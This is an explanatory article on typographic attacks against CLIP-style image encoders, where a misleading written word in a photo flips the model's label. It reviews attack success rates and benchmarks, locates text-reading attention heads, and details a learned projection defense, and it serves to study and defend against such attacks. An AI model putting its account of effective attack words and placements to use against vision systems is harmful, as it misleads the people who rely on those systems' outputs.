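# Removing text-reading features from CLIP-style vision encoders as a defense against typographic attacks

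## What is a typographic attack on CLIP, and how is a defense measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI introduced in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and training pushes the embeddings of a picture and its caption close together. The pair can sort or search images by description. The image network, called the vision encoder, is also part of larger systems, including chatbots that answer questions about pictures.

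CLIP-style encoders can read words in images, which makes them vulnerable to typographic attacks. In these attacks, someone places a misleading word in an image or a scene, and the model outputs the word instead of the object. Some defenses leave the image unchanged and alter the model's internal processing. Researchers have projected written words out of the embedding, added a learned word to the prompt, patched the encoder's weights, suppressed individual text features, and switched off the attention heads that carry text. All of these defenses may weaken the model's ability to read text, which users sometimes want.

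### How CLIP labels an image

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training runs on batches of N pairs. The two encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text, which gives an N × N table of similarities. Only the N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image i and $v_j$ for that of text j, both scaled to length one, and $s$ for a multiplier that the model learns. The quantity that training minimizes is

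$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand logarithm rewards the model for matching an image to its own text better than to the other texts in the batch. The right-hand one rewards it for matching a text to its own image better than to the other images.

This formula does not distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of its name. If a caption mentions a brand of soda and the can in the photograph carries that brand name, the model can match the two by reading the can. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suspect that the confusion comes from training images like this one, because text on products, signs and labels so often appears next to the thing it names. They did not test this by training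 a model on images without text. CLIP clearly does learn to read, since *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists optical character recognition (OCR) among the tasks it learned during training.

After training, CLIP can sort images into classes it never trained on, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes down the candidate class names, usually inside a template such as "A photo of a {object}", and the text encoder embeds each one. The class whose text embedding has the highest cosine with the image embedding $u$ is the answer. To get probabilities, the program applies the same exponential formula as in training:

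$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u\cdot v_j}}$$

The best-known typographic attack shows how a written word changes these numbers. OpenAI photographed a Granny Smith apple, first bare and then with a paper note reading "iPod" stuck to it. (Materzyńska and colleagues give the word as "iPad", as retellings often do.) AutoGluon's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for an open-source machine-learning library, runs CLIP on both photographs with six candidate labels: Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster and dough.

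| | Bare apple | Apple with "iPod" note |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Granny Smith" | 99.85% | 2.4% |
| Probability of "iPod" | 0.13% | 97.6% |
| Cosine for "Granny Smith" minus cosine for "iPod" (if s = 100) | +0.067 | −0.037 |

The tutorial prints only the probabilities. The last row is calculated from them, since the difference between two cosines equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by $s$. With $s$ = 100, the usual value in the released models, the note changed this difference by about 0.10. That is a modest shift, since cosines range from −1 to 1, but multiplying it by 100 was enough to reverse the probabilities almost completely.

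By the same arithmetic, the embedding still seems to represent the apple after the note is attached, though one photograph is weak evidence. The cosine similarity for "Granny Smith" exceeded those for the four unrelated labels by 0.09 to 0.11 on the bare photograph and by 0.06 to 0.10 with the note. "iPod" scored higher still with the note, and a forced choice shows only the top label. This matters for any defense that works on internal features, since it can only recover an object that the encoder still represents.

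### Patches, heads and the running sum

Most experiments on defenses use CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector called a patch token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image and does not correspond to any part of it. A name such as ViT-L/14 gives the size of the network (B, L, H, G and bigG, from small to large) and the width of a patch in pixels. A 224×224-pixel image yields 49 patches that are 32 pixels wide, or 256 that are 14 pixels wide.

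The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all. For the class token, an attention head computes a weight $a_t$ for every token t, with the weights adding up to one, and copies a mixture of what it finds there:

$$\text{head output} = \Big(\sum_t a_t v_t\Big) W^O$$

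Here $v_t$ is the information that the head extracts from token $t$, and the matrix $W^O$ converts the mixture back into the format of the class token. A head that puts most of its attention weight on patches with lettering can thus move information about the lettering into the class token, though whether it does also depends on $v_t$.

A layer adds its output to the token and overwrites nothing. If $l_{i-1}$ is the state before layer i, then

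$$l_i = l_{i-1} + \text{Attention}(l_{i-1}) + \text{MLP}\big(l_{i-1}+\text{Attention}(l_{i-1})\big)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The final class token is its starting value plus everything the heads and MLPs added to it, and a final projection turns it into the image embedding. Because the contributions are summed, an experimenter can set one head's output to zero (an ablation) and leave the rest of the network in place. This does slightly more than subtract that head's contribution, because later layers then receive a changed input.

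### From a handwritten note to 99 encoders

The attack dates from March 2021. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit the idea to Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read. The group had found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a concept and to its written name. To test whether handwriting alone could mislead the model, they put wrong labels on several common items, and the classification often changed. OpenAI noted that the attack takes "no more technology than pen and paper".

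*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measures the attack's success rate with an automated test on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. The test printed a word at the same eight positions on each photograph, and an attack succeeded if it changed the model's top answer to the target class. In one example, a chihuahua with "pizza" written over it eight times went from 17.5% chihuahua to 83.7% pizza. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of images with the word "trash" (target class waste container), 62.2% with "shark" (great white shark), 46.5% with "meow" (Siamese cat), and 36.4% with three dollar signs (piggy bank). The text changed only 7 to 8.5% of the pixels.

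These rates come from words the group chose as strong attacks, partly by looking for units sensitive to particular text and partly by trying short class names, so an average word would succeed less often. The rates also come from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. The probes don't use CLIP's text encoder, so the word must have changed the image features themselves.

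*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the weakness is across CLIP's successors. Nine people photographed objects with an unrelated English word handwritten on a sticky note beside them, which gave 1,162 images with 660 different objects and 206 attack words. Each photograph also has two edited versions. NoSCAM covers the word with the color of the note, and SynthSCAM adds the same word back in a digital font. Comparing the three versions isolates the effect of the word, because the scene stays the same.

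The study covers 111 models, 99 of them CLIP-type encoders. For each image, an encoder chose between two labels, the object's name and the attack word. Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital text lowered it by 36. OpenAI's models did especially badly. The accuracy of the ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

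Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a reliable substitute for handwriting, and their counts mostly support this. Among encoders that scored over 90% on the clean images, the handwritten and digital versions of a scene had the same outcome in about 85% of cases. In the rest, the digital version was usually more harmful (154 images against 18, on average), so a test with digital text probably overstates how often a handwritten note would succeed.

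The same architecture, ViT-B/16, scored from 68% to 92% on SCAM depending on its training data. A model trained on the unfiltered CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, reached 88.7%, while one trained only on the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated a good match reached 71.2%. This is likely because an encoder that reads text favors images that contain their captions as text, so a model trained on the pairs it selects learns the same weakness. High scores should be interpreted cautiously because a model may resist written words by recognizing objects well or by reading poorly, and SCAM accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

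Architecture mattered less. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% and its ResNets, an older convolutional design, averaged 35.8%. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss, averaged 75.8%, while CLIP models trained on the same data averaged 69.0%. Models with smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable. With the same training data, ViT-B/32 scored 74.7% and ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, scored 69.2%. The pattern is loose, since the much larger ViT-bigG/14 uses smaller patches than either and scored 70.9%. Model size showed no noticeable correlation with the damage, but accuracy fell as the writing took up more of the picture.

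### The test sets

Studies of defenses use a few shared test sets. SCAM is the largest with real photographs, but several of the defenses predate it.

| Test set | Size | How the word gets into the image |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 images, 100 objects, 100 words | Mainly handwritten notes (accounts differ) |
| Disentangling | 180 images, 20 objects, 8 words | Handwritten sticky notes |
| PAINT | 110 images, 89 objects, 87 words | Handwritten sticky notes |
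| SCAM | 1,162 images, 660 objects, 206 words | Handwritten sticky notes |
| ImageNet-100-typo | Photographs from 100 ImageNet classes | Software pastes a printed word at a random position |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D | 5,000 images, 100 classes | An AI image editor draws the word into the scene |
| IIIT5K | 5,000 pictures of single words | The word is the subject of the picture |

Papers disagree about whether RTA-100 contains only real-world attacks. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 1,000 handcrafted attacks on Post-it notes, and Westerhoff and colleagues class it as a real-world set. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mixture of synthetic and real attacks.

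The Disentangling set comes from Materzyńska and colleagues, who counted 180 images of 20 objects. Liu and colleagues report 171 images in 19 categories. One missing object would explain the difference, at nine images per object, but Liu and colleagues give no explanation. The discrepancy hardly affects scores, but the set's small size makes them imprecise. For a model that scores 70%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about ±9 points on PAINT, ±7 on Disentangling and ±3 on RTA-100. A lead of two or three points on PAINT is therefore weak evidence that one defense beats another, unless the two are compared image by image.

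Hufe and colleagues made ImageNet-100-typo by assigning each photograph a wrong label and overlaying that label in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial. The dataset is large and easy to make, but the images look artificial. For ImageNet-100-Text-D, Liu and colleagues used the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit to add the name of another class next to the object as one of seven kinds of text: a neon sign, a comic speech balloon, a street sign, a billboard, an engraved metal plate, sculpted 3D lettering or a watermark. These are far more varied than sticky notes. However, the editor sometimes garbles the lettering, which weakens the attack.

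IIIT5K instead tests whether the model can still read. Each picture comes with a list of candidate words, 50 in the small version and 1,000 in the medium one, and Hufe and colleagues had CLIP pick the right word the same way it picks a class name. Even undefended CLIP models perform mediocrely on this test. ViT-B picked the right word for about 56% of the pictures with the small list and 29% with the medium list, and ViT-bigG did so for about 75% and 45%.

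### Four measures

Two measures apply to attacked images. Object accuracy is the share that the model labels with the object actually shown. The text confusion rate is the share that it labels with the written word, so it directly measures attack success (Liu and colleagues call it "Attack Accuracy"). On SCAM the two add up to 100% because the model has only two labels to choose from. With a hundred candidates, they can add up to less because the model can also choose a label that matches neither the object nor the word. If a defense cut text confusion from 50% to 10% but raised object accuracy only from 45% to 55%, the share of images given one of these other labels would rise from 5% to 35%. The text confusion rate alone would therefore overstate how well the defense restored correct labels.

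The other two measures track what the model loses to the defense. Clean accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images with no added text, and most studies of CLIP defenses measure it on ImageNet-100. It exposes defenses that work by ruining the encoder. For example, an encoder that produced the same embedding for every image would almost never repeat the attacker's word, but it would be useless. Reading accuracy, or OCR accuracy, is the share of word images for which the model picks the right word. Classifying ordinary photographs seldom requires reading, so a model can lose much of its ability to read with no visible change in clean accuracy. That loss may not matter to someone sorting skin lesions, but it will to someone searching photographs of shop fronts. Hufe and colleagues advise against using their defended models for any application that benefits from text recognition.

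All four measures are percentages, so changes in them are easy to misreport. The abstract of *Dyslexify* reports an improvement of "up to 22.06%" on ImageNet-100-typo, where the object accuracy of ViT-G rose from 46.70% to 68.76%. That is a gain of 22.06 percentage points, which is equivalent to a 47% relative increase in accuracy or a 41% reduction in errors. Liu and colleagues describe their best-case gain as "46.9%" in their abstract and "46.9 points" in their conclusion, and points is correct there too.

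## Where in the encoder does CLIP read text?

A defense that edits CLIP's internal features can work only if the encoder uses at least partly different components to read text and recognize objects, because otherwise removing one ability would damage the other. The evidence suggests that the representations of written words and objects overlap in the final embedding, but that partly different components process them earlier, and that information about text passes through certain attention heads in the later layers.

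### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Reading text in images helps CLIP match them to their captions during training, because the captions often repeat that text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text detector on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a web collection used to train many open versions of CLIP. The detector found text in 54.6% of the images. Of the images with text, 61% had captions that repeated at least one of the words exactly. Across the whole collection, about 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when counting near-matches to allow for the detector's spelling mistakes.

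Lin and colleagues tested how much CLIP relies on this overlap by erasing the text and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average cosine similarity between image and caption, measured with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing the places where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Some images matched their captions better without the text, which had been a distraction.

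LAION-2B's makers discarded pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28, which biases the dataset toward images that spell out their captions. This filter can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model could already read. Conceptual 12M, a smaller web collection built without CLIP filtering, has a weaker form of the same overlap between captions and text in images. Text appears in 37% of its images, and 6% of caption words appear in the picture (17% with near-matches).

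Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for a ViT-B trained on 3 million pairs. All the scores are low because 3 million pairs is very little data for CLIP.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.1% |
| No text in any image | 16.2% |
| Text in every image | 5.2% |
| Text in every image, but none of the caption's words | 13.2% |
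| Text in every image, including all of the caption's words | 1.3% |

Text in the picture did little harm when the caption didn't repeat it. When the picture contained the entire caption, the model could match picture to caption by reading alone, and it learned almost nothing about objects.

In a larger run, the group trained a model on 107 million pairs after removing every image in which the detector found text. They tested reading by rendering single words on blank backgrounds and measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its word. The average was 0.163 for this model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a CLIP trained on LAION-2B. The new model still reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's, which had almost four times as much training data. An encoder can therefore learn to recognize objects while reading much less, but this result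 doesn't show whether an encoder that has already learned both represents them separately.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the first look inside CLIP, describes neurons in the last convolutional layer of its ResNet encoders that respond to one subject in several forms, including text. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number at each position in the image. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". The closest counterpart the paper shows from an older image classifier, a general face detector, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

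These multimodal neurons help explain typographic attacks. A "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs printed over a photo of a dog push the model toward "piggy bank". Deleting the neuron would presumably weaken the attack, but it would also remove some evidence the model uses to recognize real piggy banks.

The same layer also contains neurons that respond to spelling. One detects the ending "-ing", and its activity roughly tracks how many single-letter edits separate a string from that ending. It works across font sizes and on rotated text. The group suspects that such neurons help the model represent text it can't fully read.

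Spelling and meaning also mix in the activity of whole layers. The group recorded the response to an image of each written word and subtracted the average response to many words. Among the resulting vectors, the nearest neighbors of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which resemble "French" and "Paris" only in spelling. Arithmetic on these vectors, such as "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" giving "Queen", worked in some cases once the group masked out the spelling neurons. CLIP could also recognize Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script and link it to the right part of the world, but the group found no case in which it linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

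All of this comes from ResNets, while most of the defenses target vision transformers, so the individual neurons don't carry over directly.

### Pictures of words and nonsense strings

Materzyńska and colleagues ran two tests on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, and the results seem to conflict. In the word-image test, they used only the image encoder. They rendered each class name as black text on a white background, embedded these pictures, and labeled each photograph with the word whose picture had the closest embedding. A photograph of a playground, for example, had to match a picture of the word "playground".

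| | Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph to picture of the class name | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Photograph to class name through the text encoder | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Random guessing | 0.27% | 0.1% |

Matching photographs to word pictures works far less well than ordinary zero-shot classification, but it beats guessing by a factor of about 57 on scenes and 106 on ImageNet. (The published table swaps the two guessing rates.) Because the text encoder isn't used in the comparison, the image encoder must place a written word near the thing it names. This is evidence that written words and objects are entangled, meaning they share some directions, so a defense can't simply delete the directions that written words occupy.

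The nonsense-string test used 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. For each picture of a word or string, CLIP had to find the matching text among 20,000 candidates, where a random guess would be right 0.005% of the time. It succeeded for 76.38% of real words and 61.77% of nonsense strings. When it had to find the picture that matched a text, it succeeded for 91.46% of real words and 79.19% of nonsense strings.

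A random string doesn't name any object, and it very probably never appeared in the photographs CLIP was trained on. The model can't solve this task by linking the picture to a familiar object, so it must be using the letters. This suggests that CLIP can read without relying on a word's meaning, though text retrieval is about 15 points better for real words.

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Training pulls a photograph of a playground and a sign reading "playground" toward the same text embedding whenever their captions mention a playground, so the two images would end up close together even if separate parts of the network had processed them. The word-image test therefore shows overlap at the output but gives little evidence about how the network processes each image. The nonsense-string test shows that part of the processing doesn't depend on meaning,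 but not where in the network that part happens. Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for it in the output embedding with a learned projection, while later groups looked inside the layers.

### What the class token contains at each layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal vector contains a given piece of information. The experimenter freezes the model, records a vector $h^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and trains only a weight matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ to predict a label from it:

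$$\text{scores} = W h^{\ell} + b$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Because it can only compute weighted sums, it succeeds when the information is already in a simple, readable form.

Hufe and colleagues trained two such probes on the class token at every layer of five open CLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. One probe predicted the object in each ImageNet-100-typo image, and the other predicted the pasted word.

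The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy stayed low through the early layers, climbed sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model. The pattern was the same at all model sizes. The difference between the two curves suggests that text and object information enter the class token through different steps.

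Within a layer, probe accuracy tended to rise after the attention heads had written to the class token and fall after the MLP. Hufe and colleagues also counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the class token. In ViT-B, attention generally increased this number and the MLPs reduced it, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. The pattern didn't hold near the end, where the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 increased the number and the attention block in layer 11 reduced it sharply. When probe accuracy falls after an MLP, the MLP may have erased the information or only rewritten it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

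These curves describe only the class token. The patch tokens may contain recognizable letters well before the class token does, in which case the sharp rise marks where attention heads copy the text into the class token. The curves are still useful for a defense because CLIP's image embedding comes from the class token. The omission of patch tokens matters more for larger systems that also use them.

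The 99% figure also overstates how well CLIP reads. The probe only had to distinguish 100 printed words, and it was trained on examples of each. ViT-B's mediocre score on IIIT5K is a better measure of its reading ability.

### Giving each head a description in words

Attention heads add the text, but a large encoder has hundreds of them. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found a way to describe what individual heads contribute. Their method relies on the running sum in the residual stream. Leaving aside some normalization steps, the image embedding before scaling is

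$$P z_0 + \sum_{\ell,h} c_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} P m_{\ell}$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting value of the class token, $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds to it, and $P$ is the final projection. $c_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ after projection by $P$. Each $c_{\ell,h}$ lies in the space that CLIP's image and text embeddings share, so researchers can compare each head's contribution with the embedding of any sentence.

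Gandelsman and colleagues first measured which terms matter for recognizing objects. They replaced a term with its average over many images, which removes its information about the particular image. Replacing all the MLP terms this way lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Replacing the attention terms from all but the last four layers also made little difference, but replacing those from the last four as well eliminated most of the accuracy.

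These tests measure only direct effects, meaning what a component adds to the final sum, so they would miss an early head that matters by changing what later layers receive. They also used ordinary photographs, which seldom require reading. The results therefore don't contradict those of Hufe and colleagues, who used probes and found that text information enters the class token over a wider range of layers.

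The next step was an algorithm called TextSpan, which the group ran on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L. It starts from 3,498 image descriptions, most of them general sentences that ChatGPT wrote. For one head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's contribution for many images.
2. For each description, compute how strongly every contribution points in that description's direction, and how much this value varies between images.
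3. Keep the description with the largest variation.
4. Subtract its direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

The result is a short list of sentences that captures most of the variation in the head's output across images. With 60 sentences per head and every other term fixed at its average, the model kept 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

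Many lists had an obvious theme, such as colors, shapes, textures or places. The list for head 8 in layer 22, close to the end of the network, began with sentences describing photos of the letters V, F, D, T and X. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled this head "Letters". This was early evidence that a single head can specialize in written characters.

Other heads may also respond to text. The top descriptions for the head labeled "Counting" were "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", followed by images of the numbers 3 and 10. If these labels are accurate, the head responds to both quantities and written numbers, much as the multimodal neurons do. However, the labels depend on which descriptions were available, and some heads had no clear theme.

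Removing specialized heads helps a defense only if the model then loses the ability they specialize in. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land. In ViT-L, replacing the location heads' outputs with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials. The gain from replacing location heads was much smaller in ViT-H, from 37.2% to 43.3%. The experiment didn't involve written words, but it showed that removing selected heads can weaken the effect of one misleading cue without retraining.

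### Scrambled letters

A head that responds to text might be recognizing words or only detecting that something looks like writing. Liu and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a border strip of fixed size and position to each image and filling it with real words, scrambled glyphs (letter-like shapes that spell nothing), a texture, a solid rectangle or nothing. For each version, they ranked the late heads by how strongly the features in their outputs depended on the strip.

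Scrambled glyphs gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words on ViT-B/16, with a rank correlation of 0.978, where 1 means an identical order. On the larger ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.794. Liu and colleagues then compared each ranking with each head's actual importance, measured by how much object accuracy on attacked images recovered when they suppressed only that head.

| What filled the strip | Correlation with importance, ViT-B/16 | Correlation with importance, ViT-H/14 |
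|---|---|---|
| Real words | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Scrambled glyphs | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| Texture | 0.37 | at most 0.175 |
| Solid rectangle or blank | about 0.55 | at most 0.175 |

Scrambled glyphs identified the important heads at least as well as real words did, so the heads seem to detect the visual form of writing, whether or not it spells anything. This fits the nonsense-string test and is encouraging for a defense, because a head found with one set of words should also respond to words the defender never tried.

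These heads seem to send different signals for different words. If they sent the same signal for every word, a note reading "iPod" couldn't favor "iPod" over "pizza". In a related experiment with 100 different words, Liu and colleagues examined individual features in the heads' outputs. Of the text features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% had the same word on at least five of the ten images that activated them most strongly. Most likely, a head responds to anything that looks like script and then passes on information about which letters or word it found.

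Text reading also seems to be divided among heads. In two attacked images that the group examined on ViT-B/16, one head in layer 10 responded to the word "cauliflower" but not to "pot", while a head in layer 11 responded to "pot" and only part of "cauliflower". Two images are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the encoder would still read some words if a single head were switched off.

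Strips without script were of little use for finding the important heads in ViT-H/14, so those heads are fairly specific to writing. In ViT-B/16, however, a solid or blank strip worked nearly as well as real words. Some of this smaller model's text-reading heads evidently also respond to plain borders, so switching them off as a defense may remove more than the ability to read.

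## Can a learned projection remove written words from the embedding?

A learned projection can remove most of CLIP's ability to read, but it also removes some of its ability to recognize objects. Materzyńska and colleagues developed this defense after their nonsense-string test suggested that CLIP can read without relying on a word's meaning. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the final embeddings by a matrix trained to remove the directions that encode written text. They also trained a second matrix that keeps spelling and removes information about objects.

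### Removing one direction

Here is an invented example with three coordinates instead of the 512 in a ViT-B/32 embedding. The first coordinate is high for apples, the second for music players, and the third for the written word "iPod". A photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note has the embedding (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Its second coordinate is above zero because CLIP places a written word near the thing it names. The matrix

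$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third. The program applies it to the image and to both labels, then rescales each result to length one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Label "Granny Smith" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Label "iPod" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine of image and "Granny Smith" | 0.67 | 0.89 |
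| Cosine of image and "iPod" | 0.73 | 0.45 |

The projection restores the right answer here, but it can't undo the note's effect on the second coordinate. If the note had moved the image to (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), "iPod" would still score higher after the projection, 0.89 to 0.45.

In a real embedding, nobody knows in advance which directions encode written words, and those directions may not line up with single coordinates. The projection matrix therefore has to be learned from examples.

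### Six pairs and a penalty

Each training example has five parts:

- $x_i$, a photograph from ImageNet
- $y_i$, its class name, written as "an image of a" followed by the name
- $x_t$, a picture of a word or random string on a white background
- $y_t$, the same word or string as text
- $x_{it}$, the photograph with that word or string printed on it

Six pairings of these parts matter. Three concern the object: the photograph with its class name, the attacked photograph with the same class name, and the attacked photograph with the clean one. The other three concern the writing: the word picture with its text, the attacked photograph with the word picture, and the attacked photograph with the text. For each pairing, Materzyńska and colleagues computed CLIP's own training loss on the projected embeddings, which is low when true pairs match well. $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_6$ are the object losses,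 and $L_3$, $L_4$ and $L_5$ are the text losses. The two matrices use them with opposite signs:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_1+L_2+L_6-L_3-L_4-L_5+\gamma R(W)$$

$$L_{\text{spell}} = -L_1-L_2-L_6+L_3+L_4+L_5+\gamma R(W)$$

Training lowers the total loss, so it makes the true pairs easier to match in terms with a plus sign and harder to match in terms with a minus sign. The "forget to spell" matrix learns to match an attacked photograph to the object it shows rather than to the word written in it.

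The last term is a penalty, or regularizer:

$$R(W)=\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

Let $W$ have $k$ rows, one for each dimension it keeps. The penalty is zero when every row has length one and all rows are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix keeps $k$ directions without rescaling them and drops the rest. With $k$ = 512 it drops nothing and only rotates the space, which leaves every cosine unchanged. With the penalty on ($\gamma$ = 0.5), forgetting therefore has to come almost entirely from the choice of directions to drop.

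The group started with 202,587 English words, kept 20,258 for validation, and used random strings in half of the examples. Because the encoders stayed frozen, the group could compute all the embeddings beforehand. It trained each matrix for one pass over the data.

### What the matrix forgets

The final "forget to spell" matrix keeps 256 of the 512 dimensions. It was trained with the three object losses and only one of the text losses, $L_5$. The table compares it with two variants on validation data. The matching tests use real words.

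| | Undefended | Object losses only | Final matrix | Final matrix without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.72% | 51.52% | 50.37% | 12.89% |
| Object accuracy on attacked photographs | 33.04% | 41.39% | 40.62% | 9.40% |
| Attacked photograph matched to its word as text | 62.57% | 0.57% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Word picture matched to its text | 76.27% | 8.47% | 1.39% | 0.01% |
| Attacked photograph matched to the clean one | 89.97% | 97.57% | 97.84% | 23.48% |

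The final matrix almost eliminated reading, but object accuracy on attacked photographs rose by only 7.6 points. Printed text had lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 23.7 points, so the projection recovered about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining damage may come from letters covering parts of the picture, and some from the projection itself, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.4 points. On these figures, the defense raises overall accuracy only if more than about 46% of the images carry added text.

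The printed strings in this test were random words and nonsense, and were rarely the name of another class. The test therefore measures how much irrelevant text affects the model, which is a milder problem than an attacker writing the name of a wrong class.

The text loss added little to the defense. Without it, both accuracies were about a point higher, although the model could still match 8.47% of images of words to their text. Training the matrix to preserve information about objects was enough to remove most of the information about written words.

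Without the penalty, the matrix removed the model's ability to read, but clean accuracy fell to 12.89% and the model could no longer reliably match an attacked photograph to its clean original. This is probably because an unconstrained matrix can satisfy the negative text loss by mapping many embeddings to nearly the same direction, which makes it hard to match any of them to its partner.

### How many dimensions does spelling take?

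Materzyńska and colleagues chose the size of the "learn to spell" matrix by trying 32 to 512 dimensions in steps of 32, training with $L_4$ alone and testing on nonsense strings. Accuracy peaked at 64 dimensions. The final 64-dimensional matrix, trained with more of the losses, matched 91.89% of real-word pictures and 88.15% of nonsense pictures to their text, up from 76.27% and 61.88% for the full embedding. Its accuracy on photographs of objects was 0.19%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Discarding seven-eighths of the embedding improved reading, presumably because those directions mostly added variation unrelated to letters.

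The "forget to spell" matrix worked best with 256 dimensions. If all the information about spelling lay in 64 directions, a matrix could drop those and keep the other 448. The best matrix instead dropped 256, which suggests that information about writing is spread across many more directions than are needed to read it. Some of those directions probably also help to recognize objects, which would explain the loss in clean accuracy. The group chose 256 by how well attacked photographs matched their clean originals, not by clean accuracy, so another size might better balance the two.

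### Drawing with the projected embedding

Matching tests cover only the images that someone thought to include, so Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to guide VQGAN, an image generator that turns a compact code into a picture. The program starts from a random code and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the picture's embedding closer to that of a text prompt. With ordinary CLIP, the pictures sometimes spell out the prompt. Images for "peas" and "police", for example, contained letters from those words. Writing the word is an easy way to raise the similarity score, so any reading ability left in a projection should show up as lettering.

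The group generated 1,000 images from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings, using ordinary CLIP and each of the two projections, and then ran a text detector on them. They counted a detection if the word filled more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt, which is a loose standard. The detection rate with "learn to spell" was 25.43 points higher than with ordinary CLIP and 54.92 points higher than with "forget to spell", so "forget to spell" lowered the rate by about 29.5 points relative to ordinary CLIP.

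The differences were larger for real words than for nonsense strings. Materzyńska and colleagues attribute this to the strings having no visual meaning, which leaves the generator little to draw except text. Images made with "forget to spell" still contained text-like textures and a few of the target words.

The version without the penalty produced images that had all collapsed into the same red pattern, so the near absence of detectable text in them does not mean it worked better.

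### Handwritten notes and other datasets

Although the training text was all computer-generated, the projection worked on handwriting. On the group's own photographs of objects with sticky notes, object accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. That is about 50 more correct answers out of 180, far beyond sampling error. (The Materzyńska and colleagues project page gives the number of images as 200.)

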